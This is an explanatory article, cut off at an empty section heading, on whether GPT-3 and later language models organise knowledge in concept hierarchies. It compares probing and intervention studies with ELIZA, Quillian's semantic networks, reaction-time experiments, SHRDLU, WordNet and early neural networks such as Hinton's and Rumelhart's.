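# Whether GPT-3 and later language models organise knowledge in hierarchical concepts

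## What the claim about GPT-3 says and how it can be tested

In 2020 the American company OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model, which is a program that continues a piece of text. It wrote well enough to start a dispute, lasting until about 2023, over how it produced such text. Critics claimed that GPT-3 has no concepts arranged in levels, such as owl under bird and bird under animal, and draws no conclusions from such levels. They considered it closer to ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that picked out keywords and filled in stock replies, than to a system with concepts.

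A concept, for the purpose of testing this, is whatever lets a system treat different things as instances of one kind and draw conclusions from that. The link between a specific kind and a more general one, as between owl and bird, is the is-a relation, which linguists call hypernymy. Concepts ordered in levels by that relation form a concept hierarchy. A small one will serve for most of the examples:

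- organism
  - animal
    - bird (owl, penguin)
    - fish (salmon)
  - plant
    - flower (rose)
    - tree (oak)

With such a tree, a person has far fewer facts to learn separately. Someone who hears that an owl is a bird can conclude that it has feathers, because birds do, and that it grows, because organisms do. This is called property inheritance, and it allows for exceptions, such as penguins, which are birds but do not fly. Part-of hierarchies look similar when drawn but do not support the same conclusions. For example, Osaka is part of Japan but does not have Japan's population.

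### From tokens to a prediction

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, or weights, which are the adjustable numbers that determine what the program computes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes its design. The program first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. It looks up a list of 12,288 numbers for each token, then revises that list in each of its 96 layers. The list for a given token at a given layer is that token's activation. Within a layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens (the model can process 2,048 at a time), and another step transforms each list separately. In "An owl is a kind of", the activation for "of" can therefore depend on "owl", four words back.

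Prediction is a matter of comparison. Every token t in the vocabulary has a fixed vector u_t, its unembedding vector. The model multiplies u_t with the last activation h, number by number, and adds up the results to get a score for t as the next token. The scores then give the probabilities:

P(t) = exp(u_t · h) / Σ_s exp(u_s · h)

The sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

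The weights began as random numbers. In training, the model processed 300 billion tokens of text, and after each batch an automatic procedure adjusted the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Brown and colleagues report that 60 per cent of this text came from a filtered crawl of the web, 3 per cent from Wikipedia, and the rest from other web pages and books. Nobody wrote a table of concepts into the model. Some of the text, such as encyclopaedia articles, states is-a facts outright, but the model was trained to predict it in the same way as all the other text.

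The training task alone does not show whether a hierarchy formed anyway, because a model could perform the task in different ways. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the deflationary view that a model does in effect what older programs did when they counted how often "dog" or "cat" follows "The best pet is a". They reply that a model will learn any distinction that lowers its prediction error. On both accounts, a model should predict "bird" after "An owl is a kind of". The accounts differ in what they predict for material that was not in the training text. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates the difference with a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, which does not give the answer to 13 × 12, whereas a procedure for multiplying does.

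### Four readings of "has hierarchical concepts"

The phrase can mean at least four things, and a model may satisfy one and fail the next.

The weakest form of the claim is that the model groups kinds, so that similar kinds have similar activations. To test this, researchers collect activations for many words and measure the distances between them. If a model groups by kind, "owl" is closer to "penguin" than to "salmon", and closer to "salmon" than to "oak". A table of which words occur near each other would also do fairly well on this test, since "owl" and "penguin" appear in similar sentences. Distance alone also can't show that owls are a kind of bird rather than the reverse, because the distance from "owl" to "bird" is the same as from "bird" to "owl".

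Ordering means that the model's activations also show which of two related concepts is more general. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) tests this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. The researchers trained it to tell from sentences such as "The word animal relates to dog" whether the first word names the more general kind. Then they swapped the two words and reversed the correct answer. A probe that had learned only to detect relatedness should do worse on the swapped pairs. For pairs with the general word first, accuracy fell by 0.07 to 0.09 in the three models tested: Pythia, GPT-2 (OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3) and Llama 3.1. This modest loss suggests that most of what the probe found did reflect the direction of the relation.

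Tests of ordering compare the model with a hierarchy, usually WordNet, a hand-made database of English words linked by the is-a relation. Researchers can use it to check the model's answers about pairs of words and to measure depth and path distance. A word's depth is its number of steps from the top, and the path distance between two words is the number of links on the shortest route between them. In the small tree above, owl has depth 3. Its path distance is 2 to penguin (through bird), 4 to salmon (through animal) and 6 to oak (through organism).

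The result of a test depends as much on the question asked as on the standard of comparison. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) describes two studies that compared Google's BERT with WordNet. Ravichander and colleagues trained a small neural probe to decide whether one word was the hypernym of another and tested it on 576 pairs. They accounted for words that had appeared in the probe's training data, because a probe trained on many examples where "animal" was the right answer may keep giving that answer. They concluded that such probes can look better than they are and that BERT does not reflect hypernymy consistently. Limisiewicz and Mareček instead used a linear probe to predict depth and path distance, and it predicted both accurately from about twenty dimensions of BERT's activations. A model can evidently represent the rough shape of the hierarchy even if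 it represents individual links unreliably. WordNet is also only one way of organising concepts, so a low score against it may mean that a model organises them differently.

A stronger requirement is that the model uses its categories, so that changing a concept's category changes the properties the model predicts for it. Ordering concepts in a hierarchy is not enough. WordNet, for example, links owl to bird, but that link alone does not establish that owls have feathers. A language model might likewise answer "Is an owl a bird?" correctly but store "owls have feathers" as a separate fact. Editing the model to classify owls as fish instead of birds would then leave its prediction of feathers unchanged. If the model used its categories, the same edit would make it less likely to predict feathers and more likely to predict scales.

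Similarity between concepts complicates the test. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) studied whether models extend a new property from a general category to a more specific one. They found that models did so more readily when the two were both taxonomically related and highly similar. A model might therefore infer that sparrows have feathers partly because sparrows resemble the typical bird. Animals that resemble a category they don't belong to, such as bats, which look rather like birds, make more informative test cases.

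On the strongest reading of the claim, the model has a general rule of inheritance that works for any content, including invented words, and copes with exceptions. Suppose a model reads "A wug is an owl. A dax is a salmon." and must decide which of the two has feathers. A model that makes no mistakes about owls and salmon may still get this wrong by choosing whichever animal was mentioned last. It would then be using categories for familiar words without having the general rule. *COMPS* (2022), a set of test sentences for language models, includes items of this sort, with and without the distracting second word. It also rewords the sentence that places the new word in its category, to test whether a model's preference stays the same.

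A test can also use invented words throughout, so that no memorised fact about real animals can help the model. In *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), every training sentence pairs a made-up entity with a made-up property ("bisder gruffles deakly"), and no sentence names a category. The categories exist only in the pattern of which entities share which properties. The training text then gives one entity a new property but never pairs that property with the entity's nearest relative, the target. *Latent Taxonomies* measures how probable the model makes the new property for the target, compares this with the probability of control properties that belong to six entities outside the target's category, and repeats the procedure with three different vocabularies. However, this tests whether a property spreads between members of an unnamed category, whereas inheritance in the strict sense passes a property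 from a named category to its members.

A rule that passed every property of a category down to its subcategories would be too strong, because many general statements have exceptions. *Birds fly* is true, although penguins do not fly. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how widely such statements vary in the exceptions they allow: *Squares have four sides* has none, *Ducks lay eggs* holds for only some ducks, and *Pit bulls attack children* is accepted as true because a few do. A system with the general rule should conclude that an unfamiliar bird flies, but withdraw that conclusion when told that the bird is a kind of penguin.

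The four readings differ in how much they claim, but a later reading does not always imply the earlier ones. For example, a hand-written program could label owl 17 and bird 402, follow explicit links between the labels and inherit properties without error, though the labels themselves would show no grouping. The critics' claim also depends on the reading. If they mean that GPT-3 has "nothing of the kind", a clear success at ordering would be enough to refute them. A critic who means only that GPT-3 lacks the general rule could accept evidence of grouping, ordering and even a fair amount of use without giving up the claim.

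### What a probe shows and what an intervention adds

Good answers are weak evidence of how a system reached them. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who collects her children from school by a route she has never taken. She may have a map in her head, but she may also have tried every street or followed a rule of thumb, such as taking every second right turn. If she fails to arrive, she may still have an excellent map, because a road may have been blocked. Tests on new material make plain memorisation unlikely, but several other mechanisms could still explain good answers, so researchers examine the model's internal workings.

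Researchers usually start with a probe. To probe for "bird", they collect a model's activations for many animal names, label each name as bird or non-bird, and train a classifier to predict the labels from the activations. The classifier is normally linear, so it takes a weighted sum of the activations and checks whether the sum passes a threshold. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that the probe is kept simple because a powerful enough one would make the finding trivial. Even a linear probe in a space of 12,288 dimensions can separate up to 12,289 points in general position into any two groups, so a perfect score on the training words is not evidence for the concept, and the probe has to be tested on held-out words.

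Success on held-out words shows that the information is present. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that it does not show whether the model's own predictions involve that information. It could be a leftover from earlier processing that no later step consults, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) proves the point with a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes three numbers i, j and k and computes three intermediate values:

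first = i + j, second = i + j + k, third = k

The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output equals the second intermediate value. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the intermediate values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first intermediate value recovers i + j without error for every input, but changing that value from 5 to 100 leaves the output at 9.

A successful probe may also have detected something other than the intended concept. Yetman reports that probes by Levinstein and Herrmann separated true statements from false ones in the activations of a Llama model with 30 billion parameters. On negated versions of the same statements, accuracy fell sharply, for some probes to below chance. The probes had probably detected something that correlated with truth in the training sentences. A "bird" probe could similarly detect wings or talk of nests.

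An intervention addresses the question of use directly. The experimenter changes an activation or a weight and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. In the simplest form one subtracts from the activation h a vector that stands for bird and adds one that stands for fish:

h′ = h − v_bird + v_fish

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction with two scores. Accuracy measures how well the parent category can be read from the activations, and causality measures how often an edit of this kind makes the new category more probable than the old one. But causality only tests the category itself. A model could pass by calling an owl a fish while still giving it feathers, so testing the use reading also requires measuring the properties the model assigns.

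The best-known demonstration uses a small GPT that Li and colleagues trained on move lists from Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. Nanda and colleagues then found, with a linear probe, that the network's activations encoded the state of each square. When they added a vector that flipped a square from one player to the other, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Yetman, who retells the case, adds that late in a game the network often computes its next move before it has computed the board. Information that drives the output at one stage can therefore have little effect on it at another.

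Interventions can also mislead. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) distinguishes two faults. An edit may leave some of the target information behind, or it may damage other properties associated with the target. For example, erasing "bird" may also erase "flies", and the lost prediction is then weak evidence about the hierarchy. A null result is ambiguous too, because a second mechanism may produce the same output when the first is gone. A persuasive experiment therefore shows that the expected properties change and that unrelated ones do not.

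### Which models can stand in for GPT-3

All of this requires access to activations, which nobody outside OpenAI has had for GPT-3 because the company never released the weights. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reported that OpenAI released no language model with open weights between GPT-2 and August 2025. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* lists Whisper, GPT-2 and CLIP as earlier open releases, but not GPT-3. Researchers could send text to GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid interface and study its output.

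Outsiders can no longer repeat or extend tests on the original GPT-3. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of retired models, gives 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for davinci, the full-size GPT-3 as sold by the company, and for the smaller curie, babbage and ada. It gives the same date for the text-davinci models, versions with further training that many studies also call GPT-3. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* announced that requests for "davinci" would go to a new base model, davinci-002, from that day, so an experiment rerun under the old name would have tested a different system. OpenAI scheduled davinci-002 for shutdown on 28 September 2026. By November the model was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming retirements, which is consistent with a shutdown on schedule but does not confirm it. Published answers from the original GPT-3 remain direct evidence about it.

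Tests of GPT-3's internals have to use other models in its place. The closest is GPT-2. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the same architecture and the same way of cutting text into tokens, except that some of its layers attend mainly to nearby tokens. The main difference is size, since GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion. If GPT-2 has some form of hierarchy, GPT-3 very probably has it too, because it is a much larger model trained with the same objective on a broader range of text. The absence of a hierarchy in GPT-2 would be only weak evidence that GPT-3 lacks one, because Brown and colleagues found that performance on most tasks rose with size. The same reasoning largely applies to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that the research group EleutherAI published in 2021 as an open counterpart to GPT-3.

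Results from Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the open models of Meta, Google and Alibaba, are less direct evidence about GPT-3. These models date from 2023 or later, and their makers trained them on several times as much text as GPT-3 received, often with further training on instructions. If one of them succeeds, that shows that predicting text can produce a concept hierarchy, but not that GPT-3 had one in 2020. Failure is in some ways more informative, because it would be surprising if GPT-3 could carry a property from owl to wug when a later and stronger model cannot. BERT differs from GPT-3 more than any of these models do, because it learns by filling in blanks using the words on both sides.

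## ELIZA and the concept hierarchies written by hand, 1966 to 1995

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, kept ELIZA's rules about words in a script, a separate file that a person can read and edit. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains how the program works and prints in full DOCTOR, the script that made it answer roughly as a psychotherapist would. Anyone can read DOCTOR to find out whether it contains a concept hierarchy, without the problems of access that GPT-3 presents.

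Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the role of a therapist because a psychiatrist who hears about a boat ride can answer "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. The program therefore needed almost no stored facts about the world, and Weizenbaum was not trying to model knowledge. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that he wanted a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, and that people later mistook the program for an attempt at a chatbot.

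### How DOCTOR produces a reply

In the conversation Weizenbaum printed, a user types "Perhaps I could learn to get along with my mother", and ELIZA answers "Tell me more about your family".

The program first looks up each word, from left to right, in a dictionary of keywords built from the script. As it scans, it also swaps first and second person, so "I" becomes "you" and "my" becomes "your". The keywords in the sentence are "perhaps", "I" and "my".

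ELIZA then picks the keyword with the highest rank, a number that the script's author can assign. "Perhaps" and "I" have no assigned rank, which counts as 0. "My" has rank 2, so ELIZA picks it even though it comes last. Without ranks, ELIZA would have picked "perhaps", and its reply would have been about the user's uncertainty.

Each keyword has a list of patterns, which Weizenbaum calls decomposition rules. The first pattern under "my" is

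`(0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0)`

Here 0 stands for any number of words, including none, and /FAMILY stands for one word that has the tag FAMILY in the script. The pattern cuts the sentence into five parts:

| Part | Pattern | Words matched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | perhaps you could learn to get along with |
| 2 | YOUR | your |
| 3 | 0 | (none) |
| 4 | /FAMILY | mother |
| 5 | 0 | (none) |

Each pattern has several reply templates, called reassembly rules. Where a template contains a number, ELIZA inserts the part of the sentence with that number. The first template for this pattern has no number, so ELIZA replies with the fixed sentence about the user's family. The next time the pattern matches, ELIZA uses the second template, "Who else in your family" followed by part 5. If the user types "My mother takes care of me", part 5 is "takes care of you", and ELIZA asks "Who else in your family takes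 care of you?"

If the first pattern fails, ELIZA tries the next one under the same keyword. Earlier in the conversation the user had written "my boyfriend made me come here". "Boyfriend" has no FAMILY tag, so the program used a pattern that matches any sentence containing "my", and returned the user's words with the pronouns exchanged. Whenever "my" is the selected keyword, ELIZA also runs the sentence through one of four extra templates and stores the result in a queue for later use.

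That queue produced the most impressive line of the conversation. The user typed "Bullies", which is not a keyword, so ELIZA took the oldest remark from the queue and asked whether this had "anything to do with the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". Any other word that was not a keyword would have produced the same reply, so the reply does not show that the program had connected bullies with the boyfriend. When the queue is empty, or a counter is not at the right point, ELIZA uses a remark that fits anywhere, such as "Please go on".

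### The words that DOCTOR groups together

The FAMILY tag is a small piece of category knowledge that let ELIZA treat different things as instances of one kind, at least when choosing a reply. Weizenbaum's printed script gives the tag to eight words: mother, mom, father, dad, sister, brother, wife and children. The program uses one pattern for all of them and keeps one shared place in the list of reply templates. In the printed conversation, two sentences about the user's mother used the first two templates, and two later sentences about her father received the third and fourth.

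The list omits husband, son and daughter, so a sentence about a husband goes to the general pattern for "my", which also handles "my foot itches". The program has no way to detect that husbands resemble wives and extend the tag to them. DOCTOR has one other working class, BELIEF, which covers feel, think, believe and wish. DOCTOR also groups words without naming the group. For example, one pattern lists sad, unhappy, depressed and sick as alternatives, and anyone who says they are one of these gets a sympathetic reply.

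DOCTOR's classes are only one level deep. In a hierarchy, some classes would belong to more general ones, but DOCTOR's tags attach only to words, and no entry places FAMILY or BELIEF under another class. A third tag, NOUN, comes closest to being a level above FAMILY, since "mother" and "father" have both tags. However, the other six FAMILY words do not have the NOUN tag, and no pattern in the script uses it.

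Some links in the script look more like inheritance. "How" and "when" have no replies of their own and use those for "what". "Why" has its own patterns for questions such as "Why can't you..." and uses the replies for "what" for any other question, much as a penguin might have its own entry for flying and otherwise take its properties from birds. But the links pass on replies, not facts, and they do not run from specific to general. "Machine" uses the replies for "computer", although a computer is a kind of machine.

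Weizenbaum used the links to avoid repetition. Without them, he explains, each keyword would need its own copy of the same rules, which would make scripts harder to write and take up storage. Hay (2024), in *Joseph Weizenbaum (1923-2008)*, compares the published script with two earlier ones from Weizenbaum's papers. In the earliest, "why" has a separate set of replies for ordinary questions. In the next, Weizenbaum replaced that set with a link to "what".

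"An owl is a bird" contains none of DOCTOR's keywords, so ELIZA would answer with a stored remark or "Please go on" and keep nothing of the sentence. It would treat "An owl has feathers" the same way. Weizenbaum wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether a subject can draw valid conclusions from what it is told, and he acknowledged that ELIZA throws away nearly everything it is told. He wanted a later program to handle a case that does require category knowledge. If a man says that he is not married and later speaks of his wife, the program should tentatively infer that he is widowed or divorced.

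These limits apply more clearly to the DOCTOR script than to ELIZA itself. On the page for his program *Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 ELIZA recreated in C++*, Hay reports that he helped show that the 1966 ELIZA is Turing complete, meaning it could carry out any computation given a suitable script and enough memory. Someone could therefore write a script that passes properties down a tree. Weizenbaum, however, attributed the limit to the program, because it stores so little from one input to the next. Either way, the limits apply to the version of ELIZA that became famous, which ran DOCTOR.

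### What the restored program confirmed

The printed script does not prove that ELIZA behaved as Weizenbaum described. In 2021 Shrager and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of ELIZA's code among Weizenbaum's papers. Lane, Hay and colleagues transcribed about 2,600 lines of code, wrote replacements for a few missing functions and ran the result on an emulated IBM 7094, the kind of computer Weizenbaum had used (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025). The restored program held its first conversation in December 2024.

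The team loaded a corrected copy of the published script and typed in the user's half of the published conversation. The replies matched except in two places. "I'm depressed" caused an error, so they typed "I am depressed" instead, and "You are like my father in some ways" produced a stray piece of code instead of a question. Both faults arose because the printout is of an earlier version of ELIZA that lacks some functions the published script calls. The replies about the mother and father came out as Weizenbaum had printed them, so the FAMILY tag worked in the running program.

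Lane and colleagues also found a complete teaching mode, which Weizenbaum's paper mentions in a single sentence. After typing a plus sign, the user can add patterns, replace templates and change ranks while the program is running. In a demonstration, they taught ELIZA to answer "hi", but "hi to all my friends" still triggered the rule for "my" until they raised the rank of "hi". The mode lets users teach ELIZA how to reply to a string of words but gives them no way to tell it a fact.

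If someone added the FAMILY tag to "boyfriend", the sentence about the boyfriend would match the family pattern and ELIZA would ask about the user's family. The tag is therefore a cause of the output, which is what researchers try to establish for categories in language models by intervening on them. In ELIZA, the tag affects only the choice of template, and the program makes that choice without using any property of boyfriends.

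### Quillian's network and inheritance

Earlier programs by Green and colleagues and by Lindsay had already organised memory as one predefined hierarchy, which worked badly when the subject changed, according to a summary by CogSci Summaries. The American researcher M. Ross Quillian developed a more flexible design, with early versions dating from 1966, the year of Weizenbaum's paper. In his semantic network, nodes stand for concepts and labelled links stand for the relations between them. *Capturing Concepts in a Semantic Net*, a report from the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, presents the model both as a practical way to store facts in a computer and as a theory of human long-term memory.

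Quillian did not confine the network to a tree. Quillian (1967), in *Word Concepts*, defines a word's full concept as all the nodes that one can reach by following links from it, together with the relations among them. To compare two words, his program searched outwards from both until the searches met. From "cry" and "comfort", for example, it arrived at "sad", since crying makes a sad sound and comforting makes someone less sad. The tidy tree that most textbooks reproduce comes from his later work with the psychologist Allan Collins. Part of it looks like this:

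- animal: has skin, breathes, eats
  - bird: has wings, has feathers, can fly
    - canary: is yellow, can sing
    - ostrich: has long legs, cannot fly
  - fish: has fins, can swim

The indentation represents is-a links. Suppose someone asks whether a canary has skin. The program looks for "skin" at canary and finds no entry. It follows the link to bird, where there is none either, and then the link to animal, where it finds "has skin". So the answer is yes, after two links, although nobody ever told the program anything about the skin of canaries. If v(c, p) is the answer for concept c and property p, the rule is

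v(c, p) = the entry for p at c, if there is one

v(c, p) = v(parent of c, p), if there is not

The same rule handles exceptions. When asked whether an ostrich can fly, the program finds "cannot fly" at ostrich and stops before it reaches "can fly" at bird. Adding a new word needs only one link. *Semantic Memory Redux*, by Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, uses the example of an invented breed of dog called the muffelet. A listener can conclude at once that a muffelet breathes, has four legs and probably barks, and Quillian's rule gives the same answers once someone links muffelet to dog. This general rule is the strongest of the four readings of "has hierarchical concepts", and a 1960s program could implement it in two lines.

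Psychologists call storing a property once, at the highest concept to which it applies, cognitive economy. DOCTOR's links to "what" had the same motive, though Weizenbaum wanted to avoid repeating templates and Quillian wanted to avoid repeating facts. Langston, in *Cognitive Psychology, Notes 8*, points out that cognitive economy came from a computer model at a time when computers had little memory to spare, and that the brain may not be short of space.

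### The reaction-time experiment of 1969

If people store facts in such a network and search it link by link, they should take longer to retrieve facts that are further away. Collins and Quillian tested this in 1969. They showed people short true and false sentences and measured how long each person took to press a button for "true" or "false". The true sentences differed in how many links the search would have to cross. "A canary can sing" requires none, because the property is stored at canary. "A canary can fly" requires one link and "A canary has skin" requires two. Other sentences were about category membership, such as "A canary is a bird" and "A canary is an animal".

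People took longer to answer as the distance increased, as predicted from a program written to save memory. For sentences about properties, they took on average about 1.31 seconds with no link to cross, 1.38 seconds with one and 1.47 seconds with two. For sentences about categories, the averages were about 1.16 seconds with one link and 1.24 seconds with two. Each additional link added roughly 75 to 80 milliseconds, and sentences about properties took longer than sentences about categories at the same distance.

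Later experiments gave less consistent results. *Retrieval Time from Semantic Memory* (Okabayashi and Amemiya, 1993) measured such times in Japan and found that most results agreed with the network but some did not. *Retrieval of words from subordinate and superordinate categories in semantic hierarchies* (Loftus, Freedman and Loftus) reversed the task, giving people a category and asking for a member of it. People took no longer to answer for "animal" than for "bird", although they should have if the only path from animal to robin went through bird. Their time depended on how common a word the category's most frequent member was.

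### Typicality

The strongest evidence against the network concerned typicality, meaning how good an example of its category something is. Robin and penguin are both one link below bird, so the network doesn't explain why people confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a penguin is. In some cases people even confirm the more distant category faster. They tend to agree that a dog is an animal sooner than that it is a mammal, although mammal comes between dog and animal in biological classification.

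In 1974, Smith, Rips and Shoben proposed instead that a concept is a list of features, and that memory need not contain any is-a links. To decide whether an Airedale is an animal, a person checks whether Airedales have the few features common to animals, such as breathing, moving and reproducing. On this account, people answer faster when the two concepts share more features. This explains why they confirm that a robin is a bird faster than that a penguin is one, and it predicts that distance in the hierarchy has no general effect on speed. The lists still imply a hierarchy, because every feature of animals is also a feature of dogs.

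Feature comparison cannot explain every case either. The listener who has just heard of a muffelet has no features to compare and must reason from the category dog. People may need neither method for familiar cases. Murphy and colleagues suggest that someone who knows a lot about killer whales may have stored "killer whales breathe air" as a separate fact, whereas hardly anyone has done so for robins. Hampton (1997) found evidence that people combine methods. How quickly they placed something in a category depended on how typical it was and, separately, on how readily people name it when asked for members of that category. Making the false sentences harder mainly changed the effect of typicality, while earlier exposure to the words changed only the effect of how readily people name the item.

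People apply inheritance less strictly than Quillian's rule requires. They may accept that a car seat is a chair and that a chair is furniture, but deny that a car seat is furniture. A network that follows every is-a link would classify a car seat as furniture.

People's prior experience of canaries and whales varies widely, so Murphy and colleagues taught volunteers hierarchies that they could not have seen before. In one experiment, the volunteers studied coloured rectangles in which one property implied another (everything brown was large, for instance). In two others, they learned nested categories of invented bugs and a tree of new categories, respectively. Response times in these three experiments did not show the pattern expected if people search through a hierarchy. That pattern appeared only in a fourth experiment, in which the volunteers learned the tree as pairs of category names,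 with little other information. The researchers conclude that people can store a hierarchy and reason along its links, but find it difficult and avoid it when they can.

If anything has hierarchical concepts, people do, yet they often answer questions about familiar animals without working through a hierarchy. A language model may likewise judge "A robin is a bird" by similarity, or recall it as a single fact, and this alone would not show that it lacks hierarchical concepts.

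### SHRDLU and WordNet

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT between 1968 and 1970. The program took typed orders and questions about blocks, pyramids and a box on a simulated table, and moved the objects with a simulated arm. Winograd arranged the kinds of things it could talk about in a small tree, in which a block is a manipulable object and a manipulable object is a physical object. His entries for verbs specified what kind of thing could fill each role, so SHRDLU could use the tree to discard impossible readings of a sentence. Users could also define new concepts. One user defined a steeple as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, then had SHRDLU build one. But every concept had to be defined in terms of objects on the table, so SHRDLU, like ELIZA, could not represent an owl.

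WordNet, by contrast, has very large coverage but does no reasoning. The psychologist George Miller began it at Princeton in 1985. It groups words into sets of synonyms that share one meaning, so the bank of a river and the bank that lends money belong to different sets. Besides is-a links, it has links for parts, such as the wings of a bird. Miller reported in 1995 that it covered about 118,000 word forms. It also has many more levels than Collins and Quillian's hierarchy, which had only bird between canary and animal. WordNet has finch, passerine, bird and vertebrate, among others. The number of links between two concepts therefore depends on who built the hierarchy, and so does any prediction about reaction times based on that number.

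### How the four systems rate

Programs written by hand in this period ranged from one with almost no hierarchy to others that consisted almost entirely of one. The table rates them on the four readings. Symbols in a program have no activations to measure distances between, so grouping here means that the system treats members of a kind alike or places them near each other in its network.

| System | Grouping | Ordering | Use | General rule |
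|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA with DOCTOR | Yes, for a few short lists of words | No | Only to choose replies | No |
| Quillian's network, as drawn with Collins | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with exceptions, once someone has entered the links |
| SHRDLU | Yes | Yes | Yes, for objects on its table | In part, since users could define new concepts within that setting |
| WordNet | Yes | Yes | Not by itself | No |

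WordNet scores low on the last two readings because it stores only links. Quillian's network scores high on all four, but a person had to decide that a canary is a bird and type it in. None of the four systems could work out a category from examples.

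## How a network can learn a hierarchy nobody wrote into it, 1986 to 2019

A program that learns from examples can form categories that nobody wrote into it. A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections, and it stores what it learns in the weights. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described a procedure for training networks with hidden layers, which are layers of units between input and output. Back-propagation compares the network's output with the desired output, works out how much each weight contributed to the difference, and changes every weight slightly to reduce that difference. The examples specify only inputs and outputs, so the training procedure determines what the hidden units respond to. GPT-3 was trained with a version of back-propagation.

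### Hinton's two families

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) tried the procedure on two invented families of twelve people each, one English and one Italian. The family trees had the same shape, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. Twelve relation words, such as father, aunt and nephew, gave 104 facts, and Hinton trained the network on 100 of them.

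The network had one input unit for each of the 24 people and one for each relation. To ask who Colin's aunts are, Hinton switched on the units for "Colin" and "aunt". The signal passed through six hidden units for the person and six for the relation, then through a layer of twelve units and a layer of six, and finally to 24 output units, one per person. The output units for Colin's two aunts should then come on. Because each person had a separate input unit, the input made Colin no more similar to his sister Charlotte than to any of the Italians.

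Hinton examined the six hidden units for the person after the network had made 1,500 passes through the training facts. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded the person's generation, with an intermediate level of activity for the middle one, and another encoded the branch of the family. None of these features appeared in the training facts, but they help determine the answers. For example, if a person belongs to the oldest generation and the relation is "husband", the answer must also belong to the oldest generation. Hinton calls such a step a micro-inference, and a single one helps with many facts. None of the six units encoded the person's sex, which wasn't useful because the relation word already fixes the sex of the answer.

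Hinton then tested the network on the four facts he had held back. He ran the experiment twice from different random weights, and the network got all four right in one run and three in the other. Four facts make a very small test, but simply counting which answers had occurred with which people can't explain the results, because none of the four people had occurred with the correct answer during training.

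A family tree differs from a concept hierarchy, however, because it links parents to children rather than general kinds to specific ones. The groupings by nationality and generation also overlap, with neither contained in the other. Hinton's network therefore shows that training can produce useful groupings, but not that it can arrange them in levels.

### Rumelhart's network of living things

The psychologist David Rumelhart trained a similar network to learn the facts in a hierarchy of the kind Quillian had written by hand. The facts covered eight items (pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon) and four relations ("is a", "is", "can" and "has"). For the input "canary can", the correct output was "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". Quillian's program would have derived "grow" by following links upwards from "canary". Rumelhart's network had no such links and was given every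 property of each item.

Timothy Rogers and James McClelland later studied how this network develops during training. They focused on eight hidden units that receive input only from the items, so each item produces its own pattern of activity. At first, all the patterns were nearly the same. The patterns for plants then separated from those for animals, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual species from each other. Psychologists call this progressive differentiation, and many studies have found a similar progression from general to specific in young children.

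The network did not need category names such as "bird" and "animal", which were among its outputs for "is a". Rogers and McClelland found the same progression when they left out the names and trained the network only on what the items are like, can do and have. The order of learning depends on which properties occur together. Besides the canary, only the robin in the training set has wings, while both the sunfish and the daisy are yellow. The network still learned that canaries have wings much sooner than that they are yellow. Wings occur with feathers and flight, so a weight change that helps to predict one of these properties tends to help with the others. The yellow items have nothing else in common, so the network had to learn the colour separately for each of them. It learned the distinction between animals and plants first because they differ in several properties at once and all eight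 items are one or the other.

Rumelhart also tested whether the network could apply what it had learned to a new word. He added an input unit for "sparrow" and taught the network that a sparrow is a bird, an animal and a living thing, changing only the weights from the new unit to the eight hidden units. The network then predicted that sparrows can fly and have wings and feathers, though it had not been trained on those facts about sparrows. For properties that only some birds have, such as a particular colour, it gave intermediate values. "Sparrow" now produced nearly the same pattern as "robin" and "canary", so the network needed no stored link from sparrow to bird.

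The network took longer to learn exceptions. Midway through training it predicted that pines have leaves, as most of the plants do, and later it learned that they don't. Rogers and McClelland could bring the mistake back by adding random noise to the trained network's hidden patterns. As the noise increased, the network lost "canaries can sing" first and "canaries can grow" last, and it again predicted that pines have leaves. Adding noise is an intervention in the sense used for language models, and it shows that the patterns affect the answers and that the general properties depend on the part of each pattern that related items share.

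This work relied on properties that people had chosen and written down. *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition* calls this a well-known limitation, which Rogers and McClelland acknowledged, and reports recreating several of their results with a network that takes raw pixels as input. The original simulations also did not show whether the order of learning was specific to one small set of facts.

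### Why broad distinctions come first

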